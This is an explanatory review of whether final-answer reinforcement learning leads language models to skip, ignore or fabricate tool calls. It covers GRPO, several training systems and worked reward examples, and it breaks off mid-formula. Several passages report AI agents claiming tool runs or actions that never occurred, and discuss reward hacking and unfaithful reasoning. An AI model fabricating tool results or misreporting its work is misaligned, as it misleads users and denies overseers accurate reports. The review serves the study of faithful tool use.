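# Does reinforcement learning on final answers teach language models to skip, ignore or fake tool use?

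## What tool-integrated reasoning is and what counts as faithful tool use

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it is unreliable at long exact calculations. Many systems therefore let the model call tools, which are programs outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or an image cropper. A tool's output is added to the text the model is working from. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between writing text and calling tools. Developers often train models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a question and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

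A score based only on the final answer shows little about how the model used its tool. The model could stop calling the tool, call it and ignore the output, or claim to have run something that never ran. It is easier to show that a trained model does these things than to show that the final-answer reward caused them, because the example data or the software around the model can also cause them.

### What happens in a rollout

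The question "What is the sum of the digits of 2^100?" is tedious to answer by hand and easy to get wrong, but one line of Python can answer it. The number is 1267650600228229401496703205376, and its 31 digits add up to 115.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the model's text, its tool calls, the returned outputs and the final answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence of triples (r, c, o), where r is reasoning in ordinary language, c is code and o is the output of running that code. The model generates r and c from the question and everything that came before, and the execution environment generates o. The triple then joins the context, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. The digit sum needs only one triple, consisting of a sentence of planning, the line `print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100)))`, and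 the returned 115.

The output can also be an error message. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) keeps variables and imports from one call to the next, so the model can inspect and extend earlier computations. When the model answers or runs out of turns, an automatic verifier scores the result. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model first wrote a depth-first search, which hit the 60-second time limit. It responded much as one would hope, by switching to a more efficient search method. This produced a list of moves, and the model wrote another program to check them before answering.

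### Why an executed program is attractive

The obvious reason to give a model tools is accuracy. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a program for each question and used the interpreter's output as the final answer. The model solved 72.0% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K this way, against 65.6% when it reasoned in prose. The researchers then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to about 23% with prose reasoning, but only to about 61% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly identical prose for the small-number and large-number versions, so its mistakes were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

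Writing code may not improve accuracy unless the code is actually run. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated writing code from executing it, using six models and 40 algorithmic tasks. Reasoning in prose gave 17.21% accuracy. When the model wrote code and then simulated its execution in text, accuracy was 17.37%, a statistically indistinguishable result. When Python ran the same code, accuracy was 48.84%. The six models (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 among them) are well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the gap presumably does not carry over to stronger systems. But the comparison shows that a rollout can contain code that looks like tool use and contributes nothing. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a gap. The chance that a text-only model reproduces a tool's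 output by luck shrinks exponentially as that output becomes less predictable from the question, whereas a model with the tool can get the output in a single call.

A program is also intermediate work that others can check by rerunning it. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) use a model to translate the question into a symbolic program, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from that program. The program therefore cannot be an explanation made up after the answer was reached. They do not claim the same transparency for how the model came to write the program. *PAL* also takes its answer from the program's output.

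Tool-integrated reasoning gives up the guarantee that the answer follows from the tool's output, because the output returns to the model and the model writes the answer. In exchange, the model can recover from a timeout, cross-check a figure or reject a result that makes no sense. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider shift of this kind, from systems in which outside code dictates each step to models that learn when and how to call tools. Another problem is that code from language models often degenerates into hard-coded, text-like scripts, as Chen and colleagues point out. For example, `print(115)` would run without error but compute nothing.

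### Outcome rewards, process rewards and GRPO

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For the digit sum, it is 1 if the answer is 115 and 0 otherwise. A process reward depends on intermediate steps, such as individual tool calls or their outputs. It might reward code that runs without an error, or a call that computes the right quantity. Outcome rewards are easier to provide because they need only an answer key, whereas a process reward needs some way of judging each step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a reward model trained with step-by-step supervision was much more reliable in mathematics than one trained with outcome supervision, but left open whether this would hold in other domains.

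Much of the research on tool use trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question GRPO samples a group of n rollouts from the model, scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that three of four rollouts answer 115 and one answers 97. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. Training then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong one less likely, and it caps the incentive for the model to move far in a single update. Some recent versions, including the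 one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages become +0.25 and −0.75 and keep the same signs.

With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in a rollout has the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probabilities of the planning sentence, the code and the final number together. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the algorithm has no explicit way to credit one step over another. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of one rollout can have different advantages.

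The comparison also gives no signal when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, because each reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For the version without the division, Chen and colleagues give the expected squared advantage as p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n) when each of n rollouts succeeds independently with probability p. With four rollouts, that is about 0.19 for a question the model gets right half the time and under 0.04 for one it gets right 95% of the time. The model therefore learns little from questions it nearly always solves, regardless of how it used its tool.

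### Two tests of faithful tool use

Tool use is faithful when the answer depends on the returned output and the model's account of the call matches what happened. A rollout can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Testing whether an answer depends on a tool's output requires an experiment that changes the output, keeps everything before it the same, and checks whether the answer changes. If the interpreter's 115 is replaced with 97 and the model still concludes 115 without comment, the call was decorative, meaning that it ran but its output had no effect on the answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a formal causal graph to apply this idea to models that zoom in on parts of an image. They replace the crop the model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image, and measure how much the model's preference among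 the answer options changes.

A model can use a tool's output without accepting it, and Xu and colleagues rightly warn against accepting tool results blindly. A model that receives 97, finds that it contradicts its own working and runs the code again has used the output, even if it returns to 115. Swapping the output once in a single rollout can therefore mislead, and it helps to look at what the model does next as well as at its answer. Tool use can also be unfaithful before the tool runs, if the call doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test in which researchers alter the intermediate result that a model is supposed to pass to a tool, then check whether the call contains the altered version or the original.

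We can check a model's account of its tool use without an experiment, by comparing it with the execution record, the log of which calls ran and what they returned. A fabricated tool claim is a statement that a tool ran, or returned some result, when the record shows otherwise. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that reported sending a message or uploading a file when the log contained no such call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) automatically compared answers with logs for 13 models. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of traces reported tool results although no call had run. Much of this happened because, when a model wrote a call and a final answer together, the surrounding software accepted the answer and never executed the call. A mismatch with the record therefore shows that a claim is false,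 but not why the model made it.

Neither test measures accuracy. Suppose the model mistypes the exponent, asks Python for the digit sum of 2^10, receives 7 and answers 7. The answer is wrong, but the tool use is faithful. A model can also give a right answer without relying on the tool, which is harder to notice because people rarely check why an answer is correct. Some definitions exclude this case. Xu and colleagues, for example, count a failure as "Tool Ignored" only when the tool is right and the model's answer is wrong.

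Faithful tool use is also narrower than the faithfulness of written reasoning, which concerns whether a model's explanation reflects what actually produced its answer. The two are defined in similar ways. *RFEval* (2026), for instance, calls reasoning faithful when the output takes a consistent position and the stated reasoning has a causal influence on the answer. But what produced the answer is internal to the model and, as Lyu and colleagues observe, usually unknown. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and measured how often 12 models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They also depend on how the cases are judged, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. Tool calls leave firmer evidence. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls through the simulated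 tools, every output matched the log except for run-time dates in forecasts. An exact match requires tools that always return the same output for the same input, which a live search engine does not.

### Four rollouts with the same answer

The table sets out four ways to answer the digit-sum question. All four end in 115.

| Rollout | What the model writes first | Execution record | What the model writes last |
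|---|---|---|---|
| Using | "Python can add these digits exactly." | `print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100)))` ran and returned 115 | "The program printed 115, so the answer is 115." |
| Ignoring | "2^100 is 1267650600228229401496703205376. The digits add up to 115. I will also run the code." | The same line ran and returned 115 | "The answer is 115." |
| Skipping | "2^100 is 1267650600228229401496703205376. The digits add up to 115." | Empty | "The answer is 115." |
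| Fabricating | The line of Python, as plain text that never reaches the interpreter | Empty | "I ran this code and it printed 115, so the answer is 115." |

All four rollouts earn an outcome reward of 1. If they made up a GRPO group, every advantage would be zero, so training would not favour any of them over the others.

The ignoring rollout belongs in its row only if the model would still have answered 115, without comment, had the interpreter returned 97. We can't tell that from the text, because a careful model double-checking its own sum could have written exactly the same words and would have questioned a 97. Finding out whether the tool call was a real check requires changing the interpreter's output and seeing how the model responds.

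The record alone is enough to judge the fabricating rollout unfaithful, even though its number is right. The rollout is fabricated because it claims that the code ran. Writing code and predicting its result is not fabrication in itself. Tong and colleagues instructed models to do this, and nobody took the predictions for real runs.

Skipping is not in itself dishonest, because the skipping rollout makes no claim about a tool and has no returned output for its answer to depend on. Calling a tool takes time, and a model that can reliably write out 2^100 and add the digits gains little from calling one. Whether skipping is wise depends on the model's tool-free accuracy, meaning its accuracy when the tool is withheld at test time. That accuracy can fall quickly, as Gao and colleagues found with seven-digit numbers. Skipping also removes the independent check that the executed program provided,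 so a reader who wants to verify the 115 has to redo the sum.

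## How models are trained to use tools, and what the reward pays for

Until 2025, developers mostly taught tool use by imitation, training a model to reproduce transcripts from a stronger one. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) mentions an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math from 2024, whose developers added reinforcement learning after imitation but published few details of how it worked with tools. Fuller descriptions of reinforcement learning with tools appeared in the spring of 2025. The methods use much the same training loop and differ mainly in the starting model, the example data and the reward.

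### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt containing a question and an invitation to write code. In ToRL, the instructions are to combine ordinary reasoning with programs and to put the final answer in a box. The model then generates several rollouts for the same question (16 in ToRL). It samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities, which gives the algorithm different rollouts to compare.

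Suppose the question is again the digit sum of 2^100. The model writes a planning sentence, a line of Python, and a marker that opens an output block. The software pauses the model at that marker, where it would otherwise have to make up the output, and runs the code in a sandbox. Li and colleagues first tried a faster way to run code, but it didn't isolate the code from the training system, so a crash could have brought down the whole run.

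When the sandbox returns 115, the software inserts it into the context and the model resumes writing. If the code fails, ToRL passes on only the last line of the error message, since the rest is mostly file paths. It also limits the number of calls to save time. A training step took 118 seconds on average without tools, 237 seconds with up to one call per rollout, and 288 seconds with up to two. ToRL allows one call by default, and the software does not run any code the model writes after that.

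The output is now part of the rollout, but the model didn't write it, so training shouldn't make the model more likely to write it. Developers therefore mask it, which means leaving its tokens out of the training objective. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, write the objective as follows, with n rollouts per question:

J = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Σₜ mᵢₜ) Σₜ mᵢₜ · min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) ]

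Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the probability of token t under the current model with its probability under the model that generated the rollout, and the clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. The mask mᵢₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the tool returned. In the digit-sum rollout, the 115 from Python has a mask of 0 and the 115 in the closing sentence has a mask of 1. Li and colleagues report that masking made training much more stable because it kept the model from memorising particular tool outputs.

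Masked output stays in the model's context, so the model can still use the returned 115 when it writes its closing sentence. Masking therefore doesn't teach the model to ignore outputs, but anything the model learns about using them has to come through the tokens it writes afterwards.

Finally, a program checks the answer against the key, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model.

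### What the pause prevents

The pause makes it hard for a model to fake an output inside the loop. Xue and colleagues stop generation after every complete code block and always append the real result to keep the model from inventing one. This works as long as the software recognises the code and runs it.

Outside that exchange, the model can write anything. It can say "I checked this with Python" without writing any code, or misreport a real output in its final summary, and neither would trigger a pause. Once a ToRL model has used its one call, the software ignores further code, so the model could apparently open an output block and fill it in itself. The mask covers only tokens that the tool returned, so training would treat the invented output as the model's own text and reinforce it whenever the answer was right.

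In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on transcripts of tool use, then tested it without access to a code sandbox. On one competition problem, it wrote Python, invented the output, drew conclusions from it and wrote more Python. Eventually it repeated nearly the same line over 1,500 times and ran out of tokens without answering. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics questions, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Mixing text-only transcripts into the training data brought accuracy back up to 49.0%. The model was fabricating outputs after supervised training but before the project's reinforcement learning began, so the outcome reward in that later stage can't have been the cause.

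### Rewards for the answer alone

ToRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, regardless of what the tool did. Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 when code failed to run, but left this penalty out of their default reward. It didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it encouraged the model to write overly simple code. They trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, without first showing them examples of tool use. The larger model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 14 points higher than with reinforcement learning without a tool. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the difference is about four questions.

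Over the first 100 training steps, the share of ToRL responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. So an outcome reward can increase tool use, at least in a model that already writes code in 40% of its responses. The share of code that came before the final answer also rose, which is encouraging because code that runs after the answer can't have influenced it, though running code first doesn't guarantee that it influenced the answer.

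*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward of 1 or −1 but begins with a cold start, which trains the model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. To make the examples, the researchers took text-only solutions, prompted a model to replace manual calculations with code and its output, and discarded examples with bad formatting or wrong answers. Neither check tests whether the answer depends on the code. Each original solution had already reached its answer without code, so a cold start like this could conceivably teach the model to make some calls that don't affect the answer.

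For the reinforcement learning stage, Feng and colleagues chose not to reward the model for writing code that runs, partly to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. They used PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds. After 400 steps, their version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 67.0% on AIME 2024. It had scored 40.9% after the cold start alone. Text-only reinforcement learning reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

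*ReTool* (2025), a preprint, reports that by the end of training nearly 98% of the model's responses contained code, the programs were almost five times as long as before, and the model called the interpreter earlier in its responses. The number of correct pieces of code on the test questions rose from about 1,000 to 5,000. The large advantage over text-only training suggests that the code helped overall, but these counts don't show which answers depended on it.

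Xue and colleagues also start from base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and give a single reward at the end of each rollout based on whether it succeeded. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for a text-only baseline. Before training, access to the tool lowered the base model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 51.9% to 18.0%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns reached only 20.8% on AIME 2024 in the same set-up. Xue and colleagues attribute this to tool outputs that differ from the text the model learned from. After reading such an output, the model starts producing improbable tokens, which cause huge, destabilising updates. A rollout that goes wrong in its last turn also gets a single bad score, which penalises any sensible tool calls it made earlier. Xue and colleagues say this pushes the model towards answering in a single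 turn.

Their solution keeps the reward unchanged but discards every rollout that contains a "void turn", meaning a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer. This filter improved results substantially, which is a reason to be careful about blaming an outcome reward for poor tool use, because the same reward can work well or badly depending on which rollouts are used to update the model.

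Xue and colleagues also used a language model to classify correct responses from their 32-billion-parameter model and from ReTool. By this classification, 46.5% of their model's responses used separate programs for separate parts of the problem, compared with 18.9% for ReTool, and 38.0% repaired faulty code, compared with 25.8%. They credit training their model without a cold start. This is plausible, but one project started from a base model and the other from an instruction-tuned one, which could also explain the difference. ReTool was still more accurate on AIME 2024, at 67.0% compared with 59.9%.

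*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* applies an outcome reward to stronger models, Qwen3 "thinking" models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. When offered a Python tool, these models averaged 0.07 and 0.00 calls per rollout, and their accuracy on BeyondAIME fell by 4 and 8 points. Training starts with supervised learning on transcripts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The reinforcement learning stage then rewards only correct answers. The researchers considered a bonus for calling the tool but rejected it as hard to tune and open to reward hacking. Instead, they assembled 4,325 very difficult questions, hoping the model would need the tool to solve them.

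The resulting models, called TRICE, scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025 with the tool, compared with 82.5% and 88.8% for the original models without it. The smaller model called the tool more often as reinforcement learning went on, though it was not rewarded for doing so.

However, the researchers started reinforcement learning from three stages of the larger model's supervised training, and it collapsed from all but the middle one. At the earliest stage, the model already called the tool often but used it badly, and the researchers say the outcome reward amplified these bad patterns.

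### Small payments for format and brevity

R1-Code-Interpreter, the system by Chen and colleagues that solved the block-stacking puzzle, was trained with something close to an outcome reward. The reward function gives 1.0 for a correct answer. It adds 0.1 if every intermediate response follows the required format, subtracts 0.1 if any does not, and subtracts 0.1 if the rollout takes more than six turns. A correct, well-formatted rollout of six turns or fewer therefore receives 1.1 whether or not it calls a tool.

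On questions the model always gets right, these small terms provide the only learning signal, and they can have a large effect. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and well formatted, but one takes seven turns, so the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.58 for the short rollouts and −1.73 for the long one. These are exactly the advantages that three correct rollouts and one wrong one would have under a pure outcome reward. Without the division, which Chen and colleagues omit in their analysis, the long rollout's advantage is only −0.075.

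Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on 6,500 transcripts from GPT-4o and then with reinforcement learning (GRPO). On 37 test tasks, the largest model scored 44.1% with text alone and 44.4% with access to the interpreter but no training. Supervised training raised the score to 60.1%, and reinforcement learning on a carefully ordered set of questions raised it to 72.4%. After GRPO, the model also used code to check its earlier answers substantially more often, as judged by GPT-4o.

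### Visual models that earn a bonus for calling the tool

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, train a model to zoom in on parts of an image. They describe the ability as "directly guided by outcome rewards", but the reward has three parts:

R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format penalises badly structured output. The last term is a bonus for zooming in at least once, multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this reward as a baseline and sets the bonus to 1.

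If four rollouts are all correct and equally well formatted, but only three zoom in, the bonus gives those three a positive advantage and the fourth a negative one. The model therefore learns to call the tool even on questions it can answer without zooming in.

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, with no cold start. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated this fairly short training with the official settings, using 80 steps of 256 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, rose from 71.2% to 90.1%. But text-only reinforcement learning on the same data reached 88.5%, so most of that improvement didn't require zooming. The tool made a bigger difference on HR-Bench 8K, which uses even larger images. Scores there were 72.6% with zooming and 60.8% with text-only training.

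During training, the model first zoomed in with little success, then did so very often, and finally became more selective and better at finding the right region. When Zheng and colleagues removed the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming in. This direct comparison of rewards suggests that, in this set-up, rewarding correct answers and good formatting was not enough to sustain tool use.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Pixel Reasoner*. Their model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can zoom in on images and select frames from videos. They first tried training it to copy GPT-4o's solutions, but GPT-4o sometimes made a faulty visual tool call, ignored the result and answered correctly from text alone. They worried that their model would learn to do the same, so for the initial supervised training they built 7,500 synthetic transcripts from a template in which the answer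 follows from the visual detail.

Under a standard correctness reward, the model then learned to bypass the visual operations. Su and colleagues give two reasons. The model was still bad at these operations, so using them often led to wrong answers, and many training questions didn't require them. They therefore changed the reward to

r′ = r + α · max(H − q, 0) · u + β · min(N − k, 0)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, q is the share of rollouts for that question that use a visual operation, and u is 1 if this rollout uses one and 0 otherwise. H is the target share, k is the number of operations in the rollout, and N is the most it can use without a penalty. The constants α and β set the size of the bonus and the penalty. If H is 0.3 and 10% of rollouts use a visual operation, each of those rollouts earns a bonus of 0.2α. The bonus disappears once the share reaches 30%. Unlike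 the DeepEyes bonus, it also goes to rollouts with wrong answers. The trained model scored 84% on V\*.

The table compares how the seven systems treat tool calls.

| System | Bonus for a call when the answer is right | Bonus for a call when the answer is wrong | Other terms besides correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL, by Li and colleagues | None | None | None by default |
| ReTool, by Feng and colleagues | None | None | None |
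| SimpleTIR, by Xue and colleagues | None | None | None, but training discards rollouts with a void turn |
| TRICE, from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* | None | None | None |
| R1-Code-Interpreter, by Chen and colleagues | None | None | Format, and a penalty for more than six turns |
| DeepEyes, by Zheng and colleagues | Yes | None | Format |
| Pixel Reasoner, by Su and colleagues | Yes, while calls are rare | Yes, while calls are rare | Penalty for too many visual operations |

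Both visual bonuses depend on whether a call took place, so a call that doesn't affect the answer gets the same bonus as a useful one. If DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner makes such calls, the bonus is at least as plausible a cause as the reward for correct answers. A bonus can't explain them in the five text systems, where a call adds no reward unless it helps the model reach the right answer.

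## Why a final-answer reward can treat used and unused tools alike

When only the final answer is rewarded, how strongly training favours real tool use depends on how often the model would get the answer right without it.

### The push on each kind of rollout

Take a single question and sort the model's rollouts into the four kinds from the digit-sum example: using, ignoring, skipping and fabricating. Let πₖ be the share of rollouts that are of kind k, and let qₖ be that kind's success rate, meaning the fraction that end in the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is the average success rate:

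q̄ = Σₖ πₖqₖ

Now suppose the model has one adjustable number ηₖ for each kind, and converts these numbers into shares with the softmax function, πₖ = exp(ηₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ). Raising ηₖ by a tiny amount raises kind k's share at a rate of πₖ(1 − πₖ) and lowers the share of every other kind j at a rate of πⱼπₖ. Reinforcement learning moves each number in the direction that increases the average reward, so the expected push on kind k is

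∂q̄/∂ηₖ = πₖqₖ − πₖ Σⱼ πⱼqⱼ = πₖ(qₖ − q̄)

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a model that mixes several fixed behaviours. The term in brackets is the average advantage of kind k, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and is positive only if that kind scores above the average. The formula has no term for tool use, so two kinds with the same share and success rate get the same update, even if one relied on the tool's output and the other disregarded it.

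Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if this continues indefinitely with fixed, unequal success rates, every kind that succeeds less often than the best one dies out. If several kinds tie for best, the ones that started out more common pull further ahead of the rest.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The shares are the same in both cases, and only the success rate of real tool use differs.

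| Kind | Share | Success rate, working code | Push | Success rate, buggy code | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.044 | 0.6 | −0.028 |
| Ignoring | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.003 | 0.8 | +0.039 |
| Skipping | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.002 | 0.8 | +0.026 |
| Fabricating | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.049 | 0.3 | −0.037 |

When the code works, the average success rate is 0.79. Using the tool succeeds at a rate 0.11 above that, so training favours it. Ignoring and skipping the tool are only 0.01 above the average, and only because the fabricated rollouts lower it. Their shares still fall, because all the shares must add up to 1 and training pushes much harder towards using the tool.

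If bugs in the model's code lower the success rate of using the tool to 0.6, the average drops to 0.67. Tool use is then 0.07 below average, so the same reward now moves the model away from the tool. Using the tool would need to succeed about 72% of the time to break even, so the model has to learn to write working code before training teaches it to stop using code. Su and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Pixel Reasoner, which was still bad at its visual operations, learned to bypass them.

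In the buggy case, ignoring and skipping tie for best at 0.8. Ignoring was more common at the start, so its lead over skipping grows. A model could therefore end up mostly making calls whose results it ignores, even though those calls never helped it, because it started out doing this more often than skipping the tool. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in an idealised version of GRPO, which it compares to natural selection. As long as some rollouts are still wrong, the correct approaches compete with one another, and the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over.

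If all four kinds succeed equally often, as in the digit-sum example, every push is zero.

### Selection in trained models

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google. They first trained it to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse, and each begins by giving a name. They then applied reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model ended up answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the two sets differed only in their labels.

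The reward did not depend on names or on questions labelled B. Those behaviours spread because they were part of the kind of response that scored best, and a habit of making tool calls that don't affect the answer could spread the same way. But the researchers built the two characters by hand, and a real model's habits are unlikely to be grouped so neatly.

In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) studied how training with an outcome reward changed models' use of habits they already had. They sorted solutions to number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics from before and after training into recurring patterns. The trained models relied more on the patterns with higher success rates, while the success rate of an individual pattern sometimes barely changed. This is roughly what the formula predicts. But the models had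 no tools, and a language model did much of the sorting.

### Every token shares the credit

The formula compares whole rollouts. Every token within a rollout has the same advantage because the only reward comes at the end and GRPO subtracts the same group average at every token, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Filler therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) observes that repeated checks and abandoned attempts also get the same credit.

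In the ignoring rollout from the digit-sum example, the model works out 115 by itself and then runs Python anyway. If this rollout scores above its group's average, the line of Python gets the same positive advantage as the mental arithmetic that produced the answer. Conversely, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TACO* that when a misleading tool output turns correct reasoning into a wrong answer, the reasoning is penalized too.

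A single update can therefore make a decorative call more likely. But correct rollouts that reached the same answer without a call make *not* calling more likely. If the call makes no difference to the answer, these effects cancel on average, because a quantity that is the same for every option the model has at a given point adds nothing to the expected update. Mishra and colleagues use this identity in their derivation. Shared credit alone thus neither systematically favors decorative calls nor removes them.

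Decorative tool calls can still spread if they tend to occur alongside something that does help. Suppose a model has a careful way of solving problems, which usually ends with a redundant run of Python, and a careless way, which doesn't. Rewarding correct answers will reinforce the careful way, and the redundant runs along with it.

The TACO experiments give some idea of how much harm shared credit does. This training method has a visual model answer just before a tool call and again afterwards. If the first answer was already right, the code and everything after it get no final-answer credit. The full method averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 70.0% for a version in which every token shared that credit. Responses also became about 11% shorter during training, whereas under ordinary GRPO their length barely changed. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of fewer needless calls,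 which is reasonable, though length is only an indirect measure.

### When the tool's output matters

The formula becomes simpler with only two kinds of rollout. Let u be the share that really use the tool and a their success rate, and let b be the success rate of all the others. The push on using is then

u(1 − u)(a − b)

For a given question, b is roughly the model's tool-free accuracy. An outcome reward should therefore favour faithful use wherever the tool's output raises accuracy, but this push should weaken as tool-free accuracy rises. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for u and 0.95 for a, raising b from 0.4 to 0.9 reduces the push from about 0.14 to about 0.013, an elevenfold drop. If the push is divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO, the drop is about sixfold. Training can itself raise tool-free accuracy, so the push may weaken within a single run.

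*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether a tool's output can make this much difference. The model must reconstruct a hidden logical rule one term at a time. At each step it receives all the earlier terms and 32 labelled examples, and must work out which three of 12 variables make up the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right (about 0.45%). The earlier terms all affect the labels, so the model must first cancel out their effects, which takes more calculation as the rule gets longer.

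Access to Python might help for reasons other than the program's output, since writing code could encourage a more organised approach, or the extra turns could give the model more chances to correct itself. To check this, Koplow and colleagues let two Qwen3 thinking models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, complete a step with the tool when they already had 31 terms. The researchers kept the successful program and its output in the context, but told the models they could not run any more code. The models then attempted the next step, with up to three revisions.

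Both models fell to around chance. Over 500 trials, the smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% on its first attempt to 0% after revisions, and the larger model's stayed at 0.4%. Neither seeing a working program nor having the chance to revise helped them. The benefit came from running the code. On questions like these, a − b is large, and a correct answer is itself good evidence that the model relied on the code's output.

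In the same study, the gap can depend heavily on the question. With 15 earlier terms, a much stronger model, Sol 5.6, got all ten questions right both with and without code execution, so a − b is zero and an outcome reward would give no reason to use the tool. With 127 earlier terms, Sol got 3 out of 100 right without execution and 50 out of 50 with it. Another strong model, Opus 4.8, got 3 out of 100 right without execution and 49 out of 50 with it.

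Koplow and colleagues didn't train any of these models with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether an outcome reward increases faithful tool use when a correct answer depends on the tool's output. They only support the first prediction's premise that an answer can depend on it in this way. On long rules, the smaller Qwen3 model often needed several rounds of running and fixing its code, while one call was often enough for the larger model. A weak model allowed only one call could therefore end up in the buggy-code case above, even on questions where the tool is essential.

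### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation assumes that success rates stay fixed, but a model can get better at coding and mental arithmetic during training. It also gives little indication of how long selection takes. With a and b fixed, the push on tool use is about 25 times smaller when 1% of rollouts use the tool than when half do. Chen, Li and Zou show that if the best pattern starts out rare and a good alternative is common, training can take extremely long to find the best one. If the model never uses the tool, the push is zero. This is a problem for models like the Qwen3 thinking models in the TRICE project, which made almost no calls before their supervised training.

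Some versions of GRPO also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with its strength set by a constant β. Chen, Li and Zou show that, with fixed success rates, the best achievable share of kind k is then proportional to

πₖ(start) · exp(qₖ/β)

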